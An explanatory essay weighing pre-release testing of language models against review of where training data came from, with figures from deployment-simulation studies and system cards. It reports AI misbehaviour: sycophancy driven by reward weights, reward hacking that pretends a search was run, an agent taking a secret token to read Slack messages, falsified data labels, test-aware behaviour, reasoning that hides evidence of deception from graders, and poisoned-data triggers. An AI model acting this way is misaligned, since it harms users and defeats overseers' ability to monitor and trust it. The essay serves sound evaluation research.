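# Whether testing a model before release makes it unnecessary to review where its training data came from

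## What do release testing and provenance review each examine?

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting what comes next. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding tools such as Cursor, whose makers often change the underlying model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company, which makes ChatGPT, released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after the model's launch in May 2024. Companies train new versions partly on usage data, which are records of how people used earlier versions, including their conversations, the ratings they clicked, and how their tasks turned out.

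Release testing examines a new version's outputs before release, using test sets, expert trials, deliberate attacks and small live trials. Provenance review examines where the training data came from, including who or what produced the examples, when, and how somebody selected or altered them. A provenance reviewer doesn't have to run the model.

### From a click to a changed model

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and training software adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. OpenAI fine-tunes on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models, so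 a newer model can learn from examples written by an older one.

The model then goes through reinforcement learning. It writes responses to a prompt, each response receives a score called a reward signal, and the training software changes the weights to make higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. OpenAI uses several reward signals at once, based on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, pleasing to users, and in line with its Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave.

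Suppose someone shows ChatGPT a business plan, gets a warm reply and clicks the thumbs-up. OpenAI stores the click with the conversation. If the conversation passes any selection the company applies, the rating goes into a dataset with many others. OpenAI has said that it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down data into a reward signal for one update in 2025, but it did not explain how. The usual method is to train a second model, a reward model, to predict which replies people prefer. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the new version's replies to other prompts.

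By this stage the original conversation is no longer visible, and the new version may never process the business plan. The conversation affects the new version only through a slight shift in the scores for replies to questions this user never asked.

How far the tilt matters depends on the weight that the developer gives to each signal. OpenAI has not published its arithmetic, but a weighted sum conveys the idea:

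total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where each r is one signal's score for a reply and each w is that signal's share of the total. Take two replies to the business plan, with invented scores. A frank one gets 0.8 from a signal for quality and 0.4 from a signal for user approval. A flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a tenth of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If approval has four tenths, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64. The order flips when approval's share passes about 0.29, and not one user's rating has changed in between.

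Cursor, whose coding assistant runs on its own model, Composer, collects billions of tokens (word-sized pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version and turns them into reward signals. It then computes new weights, runs its test suites and, if the results are good, releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release more than one version in a day. Users don't have to submit ratings. An online course by Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates Cursor's account to March 2026, gives as examples of the signal whether a user kept a suggested edit and whether the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up message.

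### What testers examine before a release

In the same May 2025 post, OpenAI described four kinds of check that a candidate model went through before an update.

Offline evaluations are datasets of prompts with some way to score the replies. OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Because the prompts stay fixed, a tester can compare the scores of the old and new versions of a model, but learns little about behaviour the prompts don't cover.

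Expert trials can catch some changes that no one had planned to measure. Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk with each new model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks" internally. They report impressions, though, so someone has to decide how much those should count against a good score.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. In 2025 most of them tested for harm that a malicious user might do directly with the model, and others tested answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also evaluated models for deception and hallucination (confident false statements), but used those results more to track overall progress than to block releases. For its most capable models, it added tests of whether the model could contribute to severe harm through cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had red teams of people inside and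 outside the company try to make the model misbehave. A red team that gets a bad output proves that the model can produce one, but failing to get one is weaker evidence, and its strength depends roughly on how much effort and imagination the team put in.

The last check was A/B testing, in which a small number of users get the candidate model and the company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It is the only one of the four checks that involves real users with their own purposes. Its results are averages, so they can hide harm to a few people. It also relies on the same kind of evidence as the reward signal from user ratings, so a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well on it. OpenAI wrote the post to explain how an over-agreeable GPT-4o update, which it withdrew within days in April 2025, had passed these checks.

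OpenAI has since added deployment simulation. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this as giving a candidate model real past conversations and examining its replies. Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a similar range of tests, covering safeguards, users' wellbeing, honesty and how the model behaves when it acts on a computer by itself. It also includes an alignment assessment, which covers reward hacking (earning a high score by a route the developer did not intend), sabotage and evaluation awareness (the model recognising that it is being tested).

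Developers also test at more points than they once did. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which itself tests models, leading companies' safety policies typically call for evaluation during training and both before and after deployment. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it wrote that it evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next. That September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. That proposal concerns the training itself, regardless of how the finished model later performs in tests.

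### Provenance, content and process

There are three ways to review a model's training, which people often conflate under a phrase like "checking the data". Provenance review examines who or what produced the examples, and content inspection examines what they contain. Process review covers what the developer did with them, especially which reward signals it used and how it weighted them.

Release testing and provenance review examine very different things. For example, a developer might want to train a model on 50,000 conversations it has gathered over two weeks, each rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

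The provenance reviewer examines the logs, perhaps without reading a single conversation. She finds that 6,000 of the ratings came from 300 accounts that were all opened on the same afternoon. The accounts could belong to a university class, or someone could be trying to plant poisoned data, which is examples supplied to change the model's behaviour. She also finds that a model the company has since withdrawn wrote one reply in ten, so that model's faults may pass to its successor. Finally, she finds that a script removed every conversation shorter than three turns, so the data excludes people who asked one question and left, perhaps in annoyance.

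The content inspector reads the conversations or runs a filter over them. He finds home addresses, some instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and many thumbs-up for replies that praise bad plans. But in the 6,000 ratings from the 300 accounts, he may see only ordinary questions with sensible answers and believable ratings. The provenance reviewer has the opposite problem, because the thumbs-up for praising bad plans came from thousands of real, unconnected people, and she would find no reason in the logs to stop them.

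Neither of them can tell which way the batch will push the model. A process reviewer needs the training configuration to work that out. If user approval has a tenth of the weight, as in the first calculation above, the frank reply still scores higher. At four tenths, the flattering reply scores higher, even though the logs and text are the same. The process reviewer would also want to know which older signal lost influence when the developer added this one.

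Most of what OpenAI has described publicly concerns content and process. On content, its September 2026 guidelines recommend that developers clean their training datasets with AI agents, manual review and quality checks, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. On process, they recommend adjusting the graders, which assign the scores, to penalise a model for exploiting its test environment. They also recommend keeping transcripts of what AI agents do in storage that nobody can overwrite. This comes closest to provenance, because in reinforcement learning the model's own attempts are training material, and a fixed transcript preserves what the model produced. However, OpenAI's stated purpose for the transcripts was to investigate incidents, not to check sources before a release.

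Anthropic appears to treat data review and model testing as separate work, since one of its system cards has a "Training data review" heading next to "Reward hacking evaluations". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), published for the European market, covers the training data for Claude Opus 5. A summary of a whole training set is a coarse provenance document, and it would not help the reviewer with the 300 accounts, who needs a record for each conversation.

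A November 2026 plan from OpenAI shows most clearly how process review differs from release testing. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, which the blogger thezvi reprints in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The first is that training did not incentivise subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions. The second is that strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion. A model could satisfy the second claim and fail the first if its training rewarded subversion but the testers never found the situation that brings it out. The other two claims concern the model's record during internal use and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion. None of the four covers who produced the training examples,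 although Apollo will have access to relevant training data.

### The two positions

Write H for the event that a new version causes serious harm, T for everything the developer learned from release testing, and O for the record of where the training data came from. The first position, in its strong form, is that

P(H | T, O) = P(H | T).

In the strong form of the claim, knowing where the data came from does not change the probability of harm once the test results are in. Two versions of a model with identical results deserve identical confidence, even if careful employees wrote the data for one and anonymous accounts supplied it for the other. In the modest form, origin sometimes changes the estimate, but too seldom or too little to compete with testing for staff and money, so testing should get most of the effort.

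The strong form of the second position is that a version trained on usage data should never be released without a provenance review, however good its test results. The modest form is that in some kinds of case, which a developer could describe in advance, the origin record changes the estimate enough to be worth the work of keeping and reading it. The usual candidates are cases involving behaviours that are rare, that appear only in certain contexts or that build up slowly across versions.

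The modest forms of the two positions are compatible, since a company could spend nine tenths of its safety budget on tests and still trace the source of every rating. One clear case in which the data's origin mattered would refute the strong form of the first position, but it would give very little support to the strong form of the second.

The strong form of the first position is easier to find in practice than in print. OpenAI's 2025 description of its review process includes no step for asking where the training data came from. The six improvements it promised afterwards concern launch approval, an opt-in trial phase, more weight for hands-on testing, better evaluations and A/B tests, closer checks against the Model Spec, and communication with users. The public list may be incomplete, and the company may well vet sources when it collects the data. OpenAI did not defend the strong form,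 either. One of the lessons it drew was that its evaluations "won't catch everything", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a pass settles the matter. Its choice of remedies fits the modest form better. Cursor's cycle looks nearer to the strong form, since good results on the test suites lead straight to deployment, and five hours leaves little time for anyone to look into sources. But Cursor already knows broadly that its data comes from its own users working with the current version.

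OpenAI's reason for giving outside assessors access is the closest a developer's own words come to the second position. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may receive model checkpoints (saved states of a model), source code, and training and evaluation data, and quotes the company's aim as to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". This is close to the modest form of the position, since OpenAI accepts that a developer's own tests can miss things that an outsider with more material might find. But training data is only one item on the list, and OpenAI did not single out its origin as the part that would help.

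## Why might testing a model's outputs be enough?

A language model can harm someone only by producing an output, such as a reply, a piece of code or a command that it runs. A slanted rating or a planted example in the training data can therefore harm users only if it changes those outputs. A developer who could check every output in advance would have no safety reason to review where the training data came from.

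Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety test as a check on whether the model did the right thing with a given input. The definition doesn't include the reason for the behaviour, so the same test works on a harmful change from any source.

### One check for many causes

A provenance reviewer can find only problems that show up in the data's records, such as 300 accounts opened on the same afternoon. Many harmful changes don't appear there. For example, a programmer can introduce a bug into the code that computes rewards, or two teams can make changes that are reasonable separately but cause problems together.

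The two replies to the business plan show how that can happen. With the same invented scores as before, the frank reply wins when approval has a tenth of the weight. If one team raises approval's share to a quarter, the frank reply still wins, by 0.70 to 0.675. If another team keeps the old weights but uses a gentler quality grader, which lowers the frank reply's quality score from 0.8 to 0.75, the frank reply also wins, by 0.715 to 0.63. But if the company ships both changes, the flattering reply wins by 0.675 to 0.6625. Every rating in the dataset is genuine, and a reviewer who looked at either change alone would have had good reason to approve it. Someone who gives the finished model a few bad business plans may well notice the flattery.

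In late 2025, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this calculator hacking and class it as a form of reward hacking. If they are right, the behaviour came from what training rewarded, and a log of who wrote each training conversation would probably have looked normal. Anyone who read enough of the model's tool use could have found the behaviour without knowing its cause.

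A reviewer also has to choose which sources to examine closely, and she can choose wrong. Reading every example wouldn't solve the problem, because data that looks harmless can have harmful effects on a model trained on it. Testing requires less access, too. An outside researcher with black-box access, who can send the model prompts but can't see its weights or training data, can run a test and publish the result for others to repeat. She can review a provenance record only if the company kept one and will share it.

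All of this supports the claim that checking every output would be enough. Testers check a sample, though, and the first position depends on how well the sample stands in for the rest. The share of replies that go wrong in real use is

r = Σ D(h) · m(h),

summed over every conversation h up to the point where the model has to reply. D(h) is how often that conversation comes up, and m(h) is the chance that the model then misbehaves. A test set gives the tester m for whichever conversations its makers put in. If they left out the ones where m is high, the model passes. If they put in mostly difficult ones, the failure rate they measure has no clear relation to r. And if the model can tell that it is in a test, the m that the tester measures may not be the m that users get.

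Outside researchers doubt that test results reliably show how a model will behave in use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it was very difficult to make results informative about settings that testers hadn't tried. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thought the problem got worse when evaluators tested groups of agents instead of single models.

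OpenAI's figures show that results on one common kind of test don't always match a model's behavior in real use. The test, called Challenging Prompts, uses real conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. On the extremism prompts, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the test couldn't rank them. In real ChatGPT traffic, their rates of extremist content were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies, respectively. For help with violent crime, the failure rate on the prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

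### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation, which OpenAI announced in June 2026, is the most serious attempt so far to close this gap.

The developer picks user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest. If someone showed ChatGPT a business plan and then asked whether to resign on Monday, the sample might end at that question.

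The candidate model then writes only the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

Next, an automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet. The team adds any important ones to its list, settles on a grading prompt for each item, and counts how often each one occurs. It then uses these frequencies as its forecast for the release.

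After the release, the team runs the same graders over real conversations with the new model. It checks whether the list missed a type of misbehaviour, whether each known type rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the actual ones. Most safety tests are not followed by a check that could show they were wrong.

Because the sample is uniform, common conversations appear often and unusual ones rarely, so the developer doesn't have to estimate D(h). Coverage then depends on how many conversations the developer replays and how well its auditor detects problems, though the method can't find anything too rare to appear in the sample.

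It also only partly tests how a model handles long conversations. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A replayed conversation can have many turns, but the old model wrote the assistant's side. A candidate that would gradually lead users astray therefore starts from a conversation that its predecessor may have kept on course. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes other tests for this, in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes during extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

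### How the forecasts compared with real use

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period covering the releases of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They checked three forecasts, one for each step from one release to the next. The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and conversations with attached files, so the results cover only part of ChatGPT's use.

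They tracked 20 categories. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, extremism and encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concerned dishonest conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned. They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One converted Challenging Prompts scores into forecasts for the nine content categories that had them. The other used each category's rate under the previous model as the forecast.

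Developers care most about whether a problem is about to get better or worse. Across the nine shared categories and three steps, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). The sample is small, and three of the hard prompts' six misses came from the extremism set, where every result was zero. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

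Across all 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so with that error the forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others, and a method that captured only those differences would still score well.

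The team also ran its auditor over a simulated release of GPT-5.1. It found calculator hacking, which the team considers the only significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT over that period, so the audit would have caught it before users did. The team calls this limited evidence because it is a single, fairly common behaviour that they already knew about. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour occurring more often than about 3 in 100,000, assuming the auditor never misses a type that occurs ten or more times in the sample.

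The simplest baseline was harder to beat. These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
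| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, and nobody would have got there by assuming that nothing would change. For fabricated facts, assuming no change would have been far better. To weigh such hits and misses together, the team scored each forecast by

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)],

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of bad replies among N real ones. The loss is large when a forecaster calls something very rare and it then keeps happening. Across the 20 categories the simulation did better in 11, but its average loss was slightly worse than that of the no-change assumption (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). Its gain on lying about tools almost exactly offset its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking tipped the balance.

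The simulation was more accurate than last month's figures in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. That is encouraging, since the large changes matter most. But a developer finds out which categories changed that much only after the release, so it can't decide beforehand to trust the simulation for those and last month's figures for the rest.

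The forecast was furthest off on calculator hacking, the behaviour the team had used to demonstrate its auditor, which it underestimated 21-fold. Someone relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear with GPT-5.4, but it tripled.

To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Because the model and the users were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the large errors did come from there, probably because the simulation ran the model through different software from the real product, which the team says it has since fixed. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is reassuring about the method in principle, but in March 2026 the company had only the flawed simulation.

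The team registered their GPT-5.4 predictions in March. After making the simulation more realistic, they replaced the predictions on 20 April, when the model had been released but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. Once they had the results, they found an error that had weakened the hard-prompts baseline and a mistyped figure that had made their own method look better. With both corrected, the simulation led the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), down from 8, and the team says that nobody should treat that result as confirmatory.

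OpenAI used the method for the GPT-5.4 release, but treated the forecasts only as a warning that would prompt further investigation if the most worrying categories got much worse. The system card forecast that 99.9534% of replies would not break the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The actual rate was 63 per 100,000. The improved simulation of April gave 37, which was further off than the original forecast.

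### Simulating agents

The method is harder to apply when the model acts as an agent, reading files, running commands and sending requests over a network. If testers let an unreleased model act on live systems, it could do the damage they are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to tell a real continuation of the session from a simulated one. It picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it. Guessing would give 50%.

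OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same kind of test on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Monitoring software rated each simulated action for severity from 0 to 4, where 3 covers things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3, its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73, and neither received any at level 4. In one flagged task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

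Those two numbers describe what each model did with the same tasks, which a record of where the training data came from could hardly have shown. The comparison gave OpenAI a reason to prefer the newer model. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about internal use, since outside users bring different tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

A well-chosen test conversation is of little use if the model behaves differently because it detects a test. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research wrote in March 2026 that such detection had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

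Williams and colleagues examined whether GPT-5.2 recognizes when it is being tested. They had a separate copy of the model classify whole transcripts as real use or tests. They also searched the model's reasoning, the text it writes before answering, for remarks about being in an alignment test and for any thinking about graders or oversight, which they call metagaming.

| | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking | SWE-Bench (coding test) |
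|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 29.1% |

The copy correctly classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each traditional test set as tests. The clues were often crude, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests were mostly school assignments or users trying out what the model could do.

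GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of the scheming tests, although it could identify nearly all of them when asked. In the rest, it may not have noticed, or it may have noticed without writing it down. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested and did not always verbalise it, so searching a model's reasoning can undercount this awareness. The problem also seems to be growing, at least in what testers can read. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more often than earlier models did.

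Simulation addresses the objection well for ordinary chat. If GPT-5.2 can't tell a replayed conversation from a live one, it has no basis for behaving better in the replay. But the team had GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations, whereas in a real release test the candidate reads earlier replies that a different model wrote. A sufficiently attentive model might notice that those replies don't sound like its own.

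The case for relying on output testing is weaker for agents. In the Astra simulation, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's sessions and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. OpenAI cautions that a mixture of models produced the original sessions, and it prefers to judge realism by how often the simulation fooled a judge model, which happened 42.6% of the time for Astra. It also found metagaming almost equally common in simulated and real sessions. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had expressed suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. The ranking of the two models therefore seems better supported than any claim that Astra couldn't tell it was being tested. Some of the suspicion has ordinary causes. A reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* lists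 tool errors and files that changed since the model last read them as triggers in both real and simulated use.

Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, drew a harsher conclusion from its own traditional tests. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

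A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra a simulated hacking challenge with internet access apparently left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked out that nobody could get hurt, the test overstated the danger. The institute was still running experiments to find out whether that was the reason.

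Deployment simulation has a related weakness, because its graders read the model's reasoning to catch deception. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. If the graders flag Astra less often, part of the reason could be that its reasoning contains less evidence of deception.

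All this counts against relying on tests, but it gives little support to provenance review. Reviewers couldn't tell from a log of who supplied the training conversations whether a model behaves differently when observed either, except perhaps where the training data included tests.

### The records that a good test needs

To replay the right conversations in a deployment simulation, a developer has to know which model took part in each one, in which product and when, and whether the user allowed this use. These facts concern the provenance of the test material, not of the training data.

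The choice of conversations affects how accurate the forecasts are. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose researchers gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to publish the transcripts. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts still identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, so public conversations can be of some use to outsiders. Even within OpenAI's own data, misbehaviour rates often changed more from week to week under a single model than between releases, though updates to the system's instructions may explain some of this. The team concluded that it should probably have used only the most recent conversations, which a developer can do only if it has dated its logs.

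A defender of the first position can accept all of this, since knowing where the test conversations came from is part of running a good test. Overlap between the test and the training data is a harder problem. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI reported two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It warned that both tests drew on the same data as the training, so they couldn't measure resistance to new attacks. For Astra, OpenAI built several alignment tests after training had finished, and it took half of its fixed jailbreak prompts from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. In each case, how to interpret the score depends on what the model trained on.

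Deployment simulation could have the same problem. It replays the conversations of users who let OpenAI improve its models with their data, so some of them could also end up in training. A model might then do well on a replayed conversation because it had already learned from it, and do worse on conversations it hasn't seen. To rule this out, the developer needs a record of which conversations it used for training.

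## How rare a behaviour can release testing detect?

A developer can run only a limited number of test conversations, so it may never see a behaviour that is rare enough. This is true even if the conversations match what users will write, the candidate model can't tell that it is in a test, and none of the conversations were in the training data.

### What a clean test shows

Imagine a model that misbehaves in a share p of conversations, and a tester who runs n of them independently, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. Each goes well with probability 1 − p, and all n go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures wants to know how high p could be without making that result very surprising. By convention, "very surprising" means a probability below 5%, so she solves

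(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) almost equals −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a test of that size would find a failure at least 95% of the time.

For a service with 100 million conversations a day, the rule gives these limits:

| Conversations tested, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that bound |
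|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The traffic figure is hypothetical but not unrealistically high. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) puts the total use of language models at billions of queries a day.

The last column gives upper limits, and the true number may be zero. But a model that fails 50 times a day would also show no failures in a test of a million conversations about 60% of the time. Fifty failures a day would be a nuisance if the model gave wrong train times, but a scandal if it talked people out of taking their medication.

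Lowering the upper bound to one failure a day takes 300 million conversations without a failure, which is three days of the service's entire traffic. The ratio is the same for any period, so showing with 95% confidence that a service averages no more than one failure a year takes about three years' worth of conversations without a failure.

### A behaviour that waits for its context

Many rare failures are concentrated in certain kinds of conversation. A model may have a disposition (a lasting tendency to act in a certain way) that appears only when a particular feature of the situation, the trigger, is present. For example, a model might give reckless medical advice whenever a user mentions one uncommon blood disorder, but behave well otherwise.

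If the disorder comes up in 1 of every 10 million conversations and the model then gives the bad advice 70% of the time, the overall failure rate is 7 in 100 million conversations. On the service above, seven people a day would get the bad advice, or about 2,500 a year.

A random test of 1 million conversations would produce 0.07 failures on average. The chance of seeing none is

(1 − 7 × 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.07) ≈ 0.93.

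The test misses the behaviour about 93% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer needs about 43 million conversations (3 ÷ (7 × 10⁻⁸)).

Most misses happen because the disorder never comes up, as is true of about 90% of samples that size. Collecting ten replies to each conversation instead of one would raise the chance of catching the problem from about 7% to only 9.5%.

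A tester who suspects the disorder can open five conversations about it. She misses the behaviour only if it appears in none of them, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Her five conversations are more likely to reveal the problem than 43 million random ones.

Still, 43 million conversations is less than half a day's traffic for a service this large, and a rich company could find a trigger this rare by replaying that many through a new model. But a replay contains only what past users wrote. If someone plants poisoned data with a secret phrase as the trigger, and plans to use the phrase only after the release, no earlier conversation will contain it. Replaying every conversation on record would then not reveal the trigger. Williams and colleagues raise a similar problem with new abilities. Old conversations may never prompt a new model to do things that its predecessor couldn't.

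### Imperfect graders and repeated trials

These calculations assume that the grader catches every failure, but at this scale the grader is usually another model, which will miss some. If it catches 80% of bad replies, the developer needs 54 million conversations instead of 43 million. For the tester who knows the context, the chance of missing the behaviour in five trials rises from 0.24% to about 1.6%, but three more trials would bring it back below 0.24%.

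False alarms further weaken a random test. If the grader wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000, a test of 54 million conversations yields about 5,400 false alarms along with three real cases. Someone has to read all the flagged replies and recognise a pattern from the three real ones.

An auditor that doesn't know in advance what it is looking for needs more examples than that, and Williams and colleagues required ten. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which left 0.5% for each. To have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times, a kind of misbehaviour must be common enough to occur about 20 times in the sample on average. Their GPT-5.4 audit had a sample of about 700,000, so its limit was roughly 3 in 100,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that would allow about 2,900 cases a day. The rule of three would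 have given 0.43 per 100,000 for the same sample, because it requires only one sighting of a behaviour that the tester would recognise.

Independence is often a worse assumption than a perfect grader. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 prompts and collects 1,000 replies to each. It has a million clean replies, but if a failure depends entirely on the prompt, it has really run 1,000 trials. A standard correction for grouped data is

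effective n = n ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of replies in each group and ρ measures how strongly their outcomes go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 1, the upper bound rises from 3 in a million to 3 in a thousand. Even with ρ = 0.01, the million replies are worth only about 91,000.

Failures do tend to go with particular prompts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in templates of school maths problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. They asked three small models to solve each version many times and took the majority answer, so that random slips would cancel out. On one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In examples from the other two models, single values accounted for 86% and 81% of the failures. The researchers saw no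 reason to expect this pattern, but found it in most of the combinations they examined. Someone who tested only a few numbers could have run the problem thousands of times and concluded that the model never got it wrong.

A model's replies to a single prompt also vary. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without trying to get round their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply to each request, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. A developer therefore needs to test many prompts, because triggers are rare, and sample many replies to each, because a model that usually refuses a request may occasionally comply.

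### Oversampling the risky cases

Testers have better options than drawing more conversations at random. Williams and colleagues suggest that future deployment simulations should deliberately include more of the conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correct for the bias. The technique, importance sampling, estimates the failure rate as

(1/N) Σ f(zᵢ) · P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ),

where zᵢ is the i-th conversation tested, f is 1 if the model failed and 0 if it didn't, P is how often such a conversation occurs in real use, and Q is how often it occurs in the test.

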